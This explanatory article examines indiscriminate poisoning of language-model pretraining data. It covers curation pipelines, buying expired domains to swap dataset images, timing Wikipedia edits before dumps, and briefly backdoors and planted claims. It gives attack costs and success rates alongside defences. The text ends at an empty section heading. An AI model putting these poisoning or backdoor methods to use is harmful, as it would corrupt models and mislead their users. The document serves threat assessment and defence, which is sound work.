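# Indiscriminate poisoning of web-scale pretraining data

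## How web text becomes training data, and what indiscriminate poisoning is

Indiscriminate poisoning is an attack on the text that language models learn from. The attacker puts bad text on the open web, where crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) will collect it, and hopes that any model trained on the crawl will perform worse in general. Security researchers also call this an availability attack, because it aims to make a system useless to its users. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to attacks on worm detectors in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. Whether it can work on a model that learns from trillions of words is a newer question.

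### Pretraining and held-out loss

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. For example, after "She put the kettle on to make a cup of", a good model gives "tea" a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) slightly, and repeats the process. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and behave well, but most of its abilities come from pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

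Developers measure the result with held-out loss, the average prediction error on text they kept out of training. The error on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, measured in nats. If the right token is "tea" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the error is 0.69 nats; if the model gave it one in a hundred, the error is 4.6 nats. An average loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven.

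Small differences in this number matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 OpenAI models on one fixed set of held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An attacker who could add a few hundredths of a nat would be doing something real, at least by the standard of the earlier years. (Losses on different texts are not directly comparable, since some text is simply easier to predict.)

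### From a web page to a training set

A web page where a retired mechanic explains how to adjust bicycle brakes, with a dozen readers' comments underneath, probably reaches a model through Common Crawl. This non-profit archive of web pages regularly releases snapshots, which are copies made at one time and not changed afterward. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, and 100% in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

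The steps between the crawl and the training set make up the curation pipeline. Developers differ in the details and the order, and the big companies mostly keep theirs private, but the Dolma 3 version gives a fair idea:

- **Crawling.** Common Crawl's crawler saves the page's raw code without running any of its scripts. The mechanic's text is in there. The adverts, which scripts load afterwards, are not.
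- **Extraction.** A program strips out menus, buttons and other furniture and leaves plain text, often with the comments still attached.
- **Rule-based filters.** Simple rules discard pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of the wrong length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition.
- **Language filter.** A small classifier estimates how likely the page is to be English, and the pipeline drops anything that scores 0.65 or less.
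- **Deduplication.** If forty other sites have copied the brake article, this step removes the identical or nearly identical copies.
- **Quality filter.** Another small model scores the page, and the pipeline discards it if the score falls below a threshold.

What survives becomes tokens, and the developer mixes them with books, code and other sources in chosen proportions.

The filters mostly score whole documents, so a bad comment beneath the brake article can get through if the article itself is good. Developers also built these filters to remove poor text, which is somewhat different from removing hostile text. Spam and gibberish resemble the junk the filters were built to catch, but text that an attacker has written carefully may not.

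### What counts as indiscriminate poisoning

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) defines the attack as one that aims to produce model parameters that broadly decrease the model's usefulness. In an example from NIST, attackers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter that learned from those messages came to associate everyday words with spam and began to block real mail. The attack made the filter worse in general rather than targeting a particular message, to the point where its owner might as well switch it off.

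Four other things look similar and need keeping apart.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a poisoned model might answer every question normally until a certain phrase appears, and then produce gibberish. Backdoors are hard to find because the model's ordinary performance can stay intact. Graf and colleagues cite a finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, but evidence on backdoors is a poor guide to general damage because teaching a model one narrow behaviour is much easier than making it worse at everything.

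An attacker can also plant a particular claim. Graf and colleagues mixed short texts into the training data asserting, for instance, that Citroen makes better cars than Renault for rough country roads, then checked whether the finished model favoured Citroen. An attacker with this goal needs the model to keep working well, because people won't take advice from a chatbot that has stopped making sense.

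Text can also be bad by accident. A broken online shop, for example, may publish thousands of pages of scrambled product codes. These could affect a model the same way an attack would, so experiments with random noise and ordinary web junk are relevant here. But an attacker can choose the text, which could make it more harmful per token than accidental junk or better at passing the filters, though it isn't obvious that one text can easily be both.

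Finally, someone can mislead a chatbot that searches the web live. If a prankster puts up a page with false opening hours for a museum, a chatbot that reads the page may repeat them the same day. This doesn't change the model, and the problem ends when the page is gone. By contrast, pretraining poison takes months to take effect, and removing it from a finished model may require training again from scratch.

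These categories overlap in practice. Graf and colleagues list "degrading model quality" as one of two broad aims an attacker might have, but their examples are making a model produce harmful outputs and making it answer certain phrases with nonsense. Both are narrower than indiscriminate poisoning, and the second is close to a backdoor.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker is an outsider who can publish web pages or alter some existing ones, and can do little else. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) assume a fairly unskilled person with little money who can tamper with a small number of web addresses. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker with no access to the developer's code, machines, data or model. Such a person can download the filtering tools that some developers publish and test text against them,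 but doesn't know which pages the crawler will visit or which ones the pipeline will keep. Some datasets are an exception because their maintainers publish the list of addresses, so the attacker in Carlini and colleagues' paper knows which pages to target. In general, the attacker spreads text widely, expects most of it to be missed or filtered out, and gets no feedback until a model is released.

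This is a much weaker position than attackers have in most older research on indiscriminate attacks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* sorts attackers by what they know, and even the least informed has access to the training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, counts anything up to 10% of the training set as a "small" amount of poison. An attacker can easily supply that much when the training set is a few thousand emails. For a model that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, 10% is 140 billion tokens, or roughly 200 million average web pages, all of which would have to get through curation.

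### Counting the poison

The poison rate is the share of the final training data that the attacker controls. Researchers measure it in tokens or in documents, and the two rates can differ so much that a rate is hard to interpret without its unit.

When poison is placed in comments, the poison rate is much lower by tokens than by documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that comment poison could reach 0.13% of Common Crawl documents. Their test comments averaged 37.5 words, and an average web page has perhaps 500, so the attacker controls only about 7% of the page's text. If 0.13% of the documents in a training set each carried one such comment, the poison would make up only about 0.01% of the tokens.

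Long documents push the other way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list the contents of MassiveText, the dataset behind DeepMind's model Chinchilla:

| Part of MassiveText | Documents | Share of documents | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (MassiveWeb) | 604 million | 27% | 45% |
| Books | 4 million | 0.2% | 30% |
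| News | 1.1 billion | 50% | 10% |
| Wikipedia | 6 million | 0.3% | 1% |

An attacker who controlled all the books would have a poison rate of 0.2% counted by documents but 30% counted by tokens.

A document's share of training depends on its length and on how often the developer uses its source. Chinchilla's training run used Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but only about a fifth of the news. A poisoned sentence in Wikipedia would therefore have been used roughly sixteen times as often, on average, as the same sentence in a news article. For general damage, the token rate is usually the more informative of the two, because the training program adjusts the model token by token.

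### The Chinchilla law

To judge what a given poison rate might cost, it helps to know what clean data is worth. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the finished model's predicted loss, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are fitted constants.

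- **E** is the floor. Even a perfect predictor would make errors, because language isn't fully predictable: the cup might have held coffee.
- **A/N^α** is the penalty for a model of limited size. It shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D^β** is the penalty for limited data. It shrinks as the training text grows, but ever more slowly.

The constants in the original paper need correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. That rounding alone changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

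With these constants, a model of Chinchilla's size (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) should have a loss of 1.974 nats, of which 1.817 is the floor, 0.082 comes from limited model size, and 0.075 comes from limited data. If poison does no harm beyond replacing good text, the loss rises by about 0.0003 nats at a token poison rate of 1%, 0.003 at 10%, and 0.022 at 50%. Replacing good text in a large dataset therefore barely raises the loss, so the attack is only worth worrying about if poisoned tokens do more damage than missing ones.

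Corrupted documents might do more harm than deleting them would. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) measures the harm using effective data, the amount of clean data that would give the same loss as a given amount of corrupted data. It cites a classical result about learning from yes-or-no labels: if a share η of the labels is wrong at random, the effective data is only (1 − 2η)² of the nominal amount. With a tenth of the labels wrong, that is 64%, equivalent to losing over a third of the data. According to the Chinchilla formula, losing that much data would raise the model's loss by 0.013 nats, more than four times the increase from deleting the bad tenth. Text isn't a list of yes-or-no labels, so experiments are needed to determine how far the result applies to it.

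All of these figures are rough. The main Chinchilla results have held up reasonably well: *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found three conflicting readings of the original model sizes, up to 15.2% apart, but the fitted constants barely changed between them. The size of the data term does depend on the fit, and with the original, unrounded constants, losing half the data raises the loss by 0.031 nats instead of 0.022. Extrapolating far beyond the models used to fit the formula is riskier still. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) compared formulas that matched the same training runs at least as well as the standard fit did, and found that their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a target loss could differ by a factor of 14 to 146. The formula is precise enough to distinguish a thousandth of a nat from a tenth, but probably not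 to make much finer distinctions at today's scale.

The effect of a real attempt depends on three things: how much of the attacker's text is crawled and survives filtering, whether that text merely wastes space or makes the model worse, and whether anyone would notice. NIST says that standard performance metrics usually expose availability attacks because the drop is large, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* adds that a visibly weakened model would fail a customer's checks. Both are mainly describing classifiers. A developer who can afford to train a very large model only once has no equivalent model trained on clean data for comparison, and a loss that is a hundredth of a nat too high may look like an ordinary result.

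## Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits as ways into datasets

Carlini and colleagues found two cheap ways for an outsider to get chosen data into a published dataset. An attacker could buy expired domains that a dataset already lists, or edit Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it.

### Buying the addresses on the list

Large image datasets are usually distributed as lists of web addresses rather than as images. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Anyone who wants to train on it runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever is there. LAION says in *Questions, answered* that it doesn't release images, and that any copy containing them is somebody else's reconstruction. Maintainers favour this arrangement because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

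The dataset's list of image addresses and captions stays fixed, but the images at those addresses can change. Suppose the caption "red bicycle leaning against a wall" is paired with a photo on a small shop's website. The shop closes and lets its domain name expire, and the name goes back on sale. Whoever buys it can put any picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that will save the new picture under the bicycle caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later downloader see different things at the same address. The buyer can't change the caption or alter copies that people have already downloaded.

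To measure the exposure, they looked up every domain name in ten datasets, from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record. They then checked which of the expired names a registrar would sell, left out names that speculators already held, and ranked the rest by images per dollar. A revised version of the paper added three datasets from 2023. Here are six of the thirteen:

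| Dataset | Released | Image links | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | at least 0.02% |

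At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, during the study, and the researchers found that same day that they could buy the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image URLs, long enough for some of the early domains to expire.

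This attack matters only if people still download these old lists, so Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets (the three that had hosted the most images, and three at random) and logged requests to them for twelve months. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received altered data. About 15 million requests came in each month, many of them from crawlers that were not downloading the datasets. The researchers therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, including at least one from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For CC3M, 64 of the 2,401 visiting internet addresses met these criteria.

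Even by that test, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the test would miss downloads that were spread across several machines or that took only part of a list. People mostly use only part of the list for the billion-image datasets.

### Looking for real attacks

The weakness had been open for years, so someone might already have exploited it. The researchers searched for domains that had changed owners and begun serving different images. Among the CC3M domains hosting more than ten images, they found one match, which belonged to a speculator who returned an advert to every request. An exact comparison of files found two more candidates, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it.

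The researchers found no match in LAION-400M. This is decent evidence, but not proof, that nobody had attacked it on a large scale by August 2022. By then about 183 million images, roughly 45% of the list, differed noticeably from the originals, and the researchers could sample only a few thousand of the domains involved. Nobody had kept the original files, so they also had to rely on a similarity score, and a subtly altered picture can still score well.

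### What 0.01% of an image dataset can do

The 0.01% threshold comes from research on targeted attacks. Carlini and colleagues ran two such attacks on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. The first attack was meant to make the model mislabel one particular picture, and it worked for 60% of the pictures they tried. The second was meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene, and it worked for 90%.

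Neither result shows much about whether an attacker could make a model worse in general, and the paper itself starts from the observation that large models tolerate a great deal of random noise. Broad damage presumably requires controlling far more than 0.01% of the data, and the last two columns of the table show how hard a larger share is to buy. Raising the budget from $60 to $1,000, a factor of about seventeen, increases the attacker's share of LAION-400M only about fivefold, because the domains that offer the most data per dollar are bought first. Buying every expired domain on the list would give the attacker control of only 0.71% of the dataset.

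A more basic problem for anyone interested in language models is that these are image datasets. Falcon RefinedWeb is used to train language models, but its public release contains links to images as well as the cleaned text of 968 million web pages (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023). The 0.24% almost certainly refers to the image links, because the poisoning study counted image hosts and found only 276 million items in RefinedWeb. Buying a domain doesn't change text already in the dataset, so a language model trained on the text alone would be unaffected. The same is true of any other dataset that distributes its text directly.

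### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia at any time, but volunteers and automated tools usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a crawler arriving at a random moment would rarely capture a bad edit.

Developers normally get Wikipedia's text from dumps, which are complete copies published by Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site. Wikimedia forbids crawling the live site for bulk copying. At the time of the study, it made the English dump twice a month, working through the articles in a fixed order over most of a day. The pace hardly changed from one dump to the next, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when the process would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour.

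Someone could add a false paragraph to Wikipedia's article on the Danube shortly before the article is copied into a dump. Even if a volunteer removes the paragraph an hour later, it stays in the dump and in every dataset built from that dump. The researchers call this frontrunning.

The researchers made no edits themselves because that would have harmed Wikipedia. They estimated how often timed edits would succeed from the public edit history between January 2021 and June 2022. They looked for comments that indicated a reversal, such as "revert", and assumed that each one had undone the edit just before it. About 32% of the reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

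An attacker can fail by editing too late, after the dump has copied the article, or too early, so that a volunteer repairs the article first. The researchers could narrow down when the dump had copied each article, but only to an interval. They gave each edit this chance of success:

chance of capture = (1 if the edit comes before the start of the interval, otherwise 0) × (chance that the edit survives until the end of the interval)

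Averaging this over all English articles, with the timing that worked best overall, gave 6.5%. This figure is cautious because it counts an edit only if it is in place by the earliest possible copying time and lasts until the latest possible one, which is probably partly why it is so far below 32%.

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of these languages were more exposed than English. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so its timing is easier to predict. Some of the lowest figures may be artefacts of the method. For Wikipedias with few edits, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, the researchers couldn't pin down the copying times well, so they used cautious assumptions that lowered the estimate.

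### Why nobody is likely to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia

The 6.5% is a success rate per edit, so an attacker would have to edit every article to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues think that Wikimedia's limits on editing speed and bans on abusive addresses would prevent editing on anything near that scale. They also acknowledge that they chose the best timing with hindsight.

In May 2026 a Wikimedia engineer, xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 174,012 edits to the English Wikipedia on one day in March. The English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so an attacker trying to poison every one during a single dump would have to make about 35 times as many edits as everyone else combined, within roughly a day. It is hard to believe that nobody would notice, or that Wikimedia would still publish the dump.

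One assumption, however, lowers the estimate. It allows only one attempt per article, while a persistent attacker could restore the bad text after each repair. Repeated attempts are much more useful to someone targeting a few dozen articles, such as those on one company or one war, than to someone who wants to damage a model in general and therefore needs to poison many articles.

### Fixes for changing links

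A dataset's maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image along with its address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different code. The download program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if the two hashes don't match. If an attacker later buys the domain and serves a different image, the program will reject it.

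Checking each downloaded image against a hash of the original blocks poisoned replacements, but it also rejects most harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M files from 2018 with what was online in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites often resize, crop and re-encode pictures. Anyone who applied the check strictly would lose 62% of the surviving images to block an attack that the researchers had looked for and not found. Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, tolerate small changes. But an attacker can build a different picture with the same perceptual hash, so they offer little protection against a deliberate attack.

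After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) began publishing hashes of their images. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. They report that LAION-400M's maintainers left use of the hashes optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Experience with two older face datasets suggests that few people use optional checks. Both had included hashes for years, yet among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, the researchers found just one that checked them. None of the three datasets from 2023, which came out after the paper first appeared, included hashes.

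The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack exposes no deep flaw, because it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade has lacked these checks. They compared the attack to SQL injection, in which attackers enter database commands into web forms. A complete defence against SQL injection has existed for years, but the attacks still succeed because programmers don't always use it. The reply seems right about practice, and the CC3M result helps to explain why, because people will tend to skip a defence that discards most of their data.

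### Fixes for predictable dumps

Carlini and colleagues suggest two changes for Wikipedia, the simpler of which is to copy the articles in random order. English Wikipedia's moderators took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If a dump took 24 hours and the order was random, a bad edit would have about a one in ten chance of being live when its article was copied. Randomizing the order would take Wikimedia very little effort, but it would fail against someone with many accounts who kept restoring the bad text all day.

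The more thorough change is for Wikimedia to hold each dump back for a while, apply any repairs that trusted editors make in the meantime, and then release it. By the researchers' figures, editors undo 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. A day's delay would hardly matter to someone who will spend months training a model. Wikimedia would need a way to decide which editors to trust, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

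It may not catch as much as the 90% suggests, however. xcollazo counted how long edits lasted before someone restored an earlier version of the page, across all of Wikimedia's sites and all years:

| Time until the reversal | Share of reverted edits, cumulative |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

These counts include every kind of reversal, and many of the late reversals have nothing to do with vandalism. On several small Wiktionaries (Wikimedia's dictionaries), over 99% of reversals came in a later month than the edit, which looks more like automated upkeep than moderation. So the table doesn't refute the 90%, but it does suggest that many eventually rejected edits stay up for weeks or months. A one-day delay would do nothing about those edits, or about false statements plausible enough that nobody questions them.

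### What Wikimedia has done since

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since rebuilt much of its dump system, though apparently for unrelated reasons. In January 2026, it decided to publish the new system's output, stop the mid-month dumps, and deprecate the old full-content files. The record of that decision, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia, 2026), describes the new files as more stable and doesn't mention poisoning.

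The new process doesn't go through the live site page by page. According to Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, it can draw on an internal table that holds the current text of every page and updates daily. The study's method of predicting copying times is therefore probably obsolete for the new files, and monthly dumps halve the number of opportunities for an attack each year. But calling these changes a fix would overstate them, because the published plans don't include a waiting period in which editors could repair the text before its release.

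The new files also come with SHA-256 checksums, as Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* sets out. The researchers recommended the same kind of hash for image datasets, but here it confirms that the file a developer downloaded is the file Wikimedia made. The checksum will still match if the false paragraph about the Danube was in that file from the start.

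The old system still produces one important file, the dump that contains only articles and a few related pages. When users asked about this file, Wikimedia said it had no plan to move it off that system. It is the natural choice for anyone who wants encyclopedia text without discussion pages, so a good deal of training data may still come from dumps made in the way the study described, now once a month. Some developers may avoid the dumps altogether and use Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service that offers regularly updated copies of finished articles. The study didn't examine the timing of that service.

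### Wikipedia's share of the training text

Even if an attacker achieved the full 6.5%, the effect on a model would depend on how much of its training text comes from Wikipedia, and for most models that share has become small. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, drew more than 75% of its training words from the English Wikipedia, and its multilingual version was trained entirely on Wikipedias in 104 languages. By contrast, Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3.

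Wikipedia often makes up a larger share of the data late in training, when developers switch to a smaller amount of better text. For this stage, the developers of the open model OLMo 2 drew from a pool of 832.6 billion tokens of high-quality text, including 3.7 billion from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

| Training text | Wikipedia's share | 6.5% of that share |
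|---|---|---|
| BERT | over 75% of words | about 5% |
| The Pile, an open dataset from 2020 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| MassiveText, as Chinchilla used it | 1% of tokens | 0.07% |
| OLMo 2's high-quality pool | 0.4% of tokens | 0.03% |
| Dolma 3 | 0.067% of documents | 0.004% |

Even these figures overstate what an attacker could achieve, because they assume every captured edit replaces a whole article. A Wikipedia document in the OLMo 2 pool averages about 600 tokens. If the attacker instead adds a 30-token sentence to each article, the share of poisoned tokens falls by a factor of about twenty. Replacing the whole article would avoid this, but volunteers spot that sort of edit fastest.

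Frontrunning could have been a serious threat to BERT, but it looks hopeless as a way to cause general damage to a model trained on something like Dolma 3. If the poison merely replaced good text, the Chinchilla formula predicts that a Chinchilla-sized model's loss would rise by about a millionth of a nat. (This treats the share of documents as if it were a share of tokens.) Each poisoned token would have to do more than 8,000 times as much harm as a missing one to raise the loss by a hundredth of a nat. Experiments are needed to measure how harmful a poisoned token can be, but that much harm seems unlikely from a Wikipedia paragraph. Graf and colleagues estimate that comments injected into ordinary web pages could reach about thirty times as many documents.

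Wikipedia remains an attractive place to plant a specific claim or a backdoor, since those need far less text.

### Lapsed domains in a fresh crawl

A dataset that includes its text is safe from split-view poisoning, but the next dataset has to come from a new crawl. If somebody buys the closed bicycle shop's domain and fills it with nonsense, Common Crawl may well save the nonsense as the site's current text and pass it on to everyone who uses that snapshot. Other sites may still link to the shop, so the new owner also takes over some of its standing on the web. People already buy lapsed domains for this sort of reason, and Carlini and colleagues list cases in which buyers used them to show adverts, spread malware or take over email accounts.

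"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also explains why its defenses don't carry over to Common Crawl. A hash check needs a trusted original, and there isn't one when the crawl is meant to collect new content. Nobody reviews changes to the whole web as volunteers do for Wikipedia, and a legitimate page can change completely between two visits. The paper raises the possibility of trusting only material that appears on many separate sites. That might work for pairs of images and captions, but for text it would throw out most original writing.

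There seems to be no published measurement of how much of Common Crawl is on lapsed domains. The RefinedWeb figures allow a very rough guess, since its image links come from pages that Common Crawl collected. If web pages lapse at about the same rate as those images did, $1,000 would buy the addresses of at least 0.02% of documents. That is around five times what the full Wikipedia attack would yield in Dolma 3, and the purchase wouldn't have to be timed. But the crawler would have to revisit the pages, and the new text would have to pass curation. Even if all of it did, 0.02% is very small compared with the share needed for general damage, and buying more would get steadily more expensive.

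Crawlers do collect hostile pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that some website owners run against AI companies, including "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb. The sites' owners wanted crawlers to read bad text, and none of them needed an expired domain to do this. These counts don't measure how well filtering works, since a page may be missing from FineWeb only because the dataset doesn't include the snapshot that contains it.

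## What deduplication and quality filtering remove

Most of what Common Crawl collects never reaches a model, and four open datasets are documented well enough to show where it is removed. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face turned 96 snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of English. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) reports cutting a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%, to make DCLM. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the counts for Dolma 3, and *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) gives them for a newer dataset from the Chinese company Meituan. The pipelines differ mainly in their settings, and *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of most Common Crawl pipelines as largely the same.

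The table shows the share of incoming data that each step removed. A dash means the pipeline lacks the step or its makers gave no separate figure for it.

| Step | FineWeb (tokens) | Dolma 3 (documents) | CuraWeb (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | – | – | 5.5% |
| Rules | – | 84.6%, with blocklist and language filter | 13% |
| Exact copies | – | 67% | 78% |
| Near-copies | 44% | 23% | 66% |
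| Further cleaning | 25% (more rules) | 14% of bytes (repeated passages) | 19% (pages with the same meaning) |
| Quality classifier | 91%, for the FineWeb-Edu version | about 67% | 32% |

These figures depend on the order of the steps. CuraWeb, for example, removes exact copies before the other steps in the table, so its rules apply to a much smaller pool.

### Blocklists, rules and language filters

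An address blocklist is a list of sites to skip, whatever their pages contain. FineWeb's covers adult sites, Dolma 3's also covers spam sites, and the one in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) covers known malicious domains. A blocklist only works on sites that somebody has already reported, so it misses new sites and bad text in the comments of respectable ones.

The rules came largely from DeepMind's MassiveText, and most are simple counts. Typical settings discard a page if it has 50 words or fewer, more than one symbol for every ten words, or bullet points on at least 90% of its lines. Dolma's rules also require a median word length between 3 and 10 letters, according to *DeGenTWeb* (2026). Graf and colleagues note that Dolma 3 requires at least two stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").

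Other rules deal with repetition inside a page. Penedo and colleagues compared over fifty statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text, looking for values that were common in the worse one. They ended up with three new rules:

- at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation (10.1% of tokens removed)
- at least 10% of the characters are in duplicated lines (12.5% removed)
- at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7% removed)

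Together these rules remove about 22% of tokens, less than the sum of their separate shares, because many pages break more than one rule. They are good at finding menus, product listings and strings of search keywords. Some other rules remove almost nothing. *DeGenTWeb* reports that Dolma's rule against repeating a word or phrase more than 100 times removes only 0.003% of characters.

The language filter's cut-off is 0.65 in FineWeb and Dolma 3, and 0.5 in CuraWeb. A page can score low because it is in French, or because it isn't in any language.

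### Exact copies and near-copies

To find exact copies, a program computes a hash of each page's text and keeps one page per hash. This step cut CuraWeb from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and Dolma 3 from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. Many of the removed documents were probably pages collected again in a later snapshot. Any difference in the text changes the hash, so the step misses a copy with a new date in the footer.

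For near-copies, most developers use a method called MinHash, which *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) calls the standard approach at scale. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so MinHash reduces each page to a short list of numbers and compares those. With FineWeb's settings, it works like this:

1. Cut the page into every overlapping run of five words. "The cat sat on the mat" gives two runs, "the cat sat on the" and "cat sat on the mat". The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two pages together.
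2. Use a hash function to give every run a number that is effectively random, and keep only the smallest number on the page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability s. Each run in the two pages is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the pages agree only if that run is one they share.
3. Repeat with 112 different hash functions, and divide the 112 results into 14 bands of 8.
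4. Treat two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band.

At similarity s, the chance that all 8 numbers in a band agree is s^8. The chance that none of the 14 bands agrees completely is (1 − s^8)^14, so the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s^8)^14. With b bands of r numbers, it is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b. At a similarity of 0.75, s^8 is 0.100, the chance that no band agrees completely is 0.23, and the chance of a match is 77%.

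RefinedWeb used 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cut-off:

| Similarity of two pages | Matched with FineWeb's settings | Matched with RefinedWeb's settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

RefinedWeb's version needs 9,000 hash functions instead of 112. Penedo and colleagues decided that the savings were worth some uncertainty around the threshold.

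These odds are for a single pair of pages, and they understate how often garbage produced in bulk will match. Suppose ten thousand pages share a template that supplies two-thirds of the runs on each page, and the remaining runs are unique. Any two of these pages have a similarity of 0.5, so a given pair has a 5% chance of matching. But a page will almost always match at least one other in the group if all eight numbers in any one of its bands come from the template, because other pages will have the same eight. The chance that a page has such a band is 1 − (1 − (2/3)^8)^14, or 43%.

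FineWeb then links the matches into clusters. If page A matches page B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, and the pipeline keeps one page at random. Dolma 3's pipeline checks the real similarity of the pages in each cluster and keeps the most recently crawled one. Neither method identifies the original, so either could keep a corrupted copy of a good article.

Dolma 3 also removes repeated passages from otherwise different pages. If a string of 500 bytes or more (perhaps 80 words) occurs more than once, this step deletes the repeats but keeps at least one copy.

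DCLM uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of everything the program has read so far. The program goes through the pages one by one, checks each run of 13 tokens against the record, and adds the new ones. If the record already contains more than 80% of a page's runs, the program removes the page. MinHash compares one page with another, whereas this method compares a page with everything before it, so it can catch a page assembled from pieces of fifty others, which MinHash would probably miss. A new run sometimes matches the record by chance, but at DCLM's setting this happens for only about one run in a hundred, far too rarely to get an original page removed.

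### Garbage that appears in every crawl

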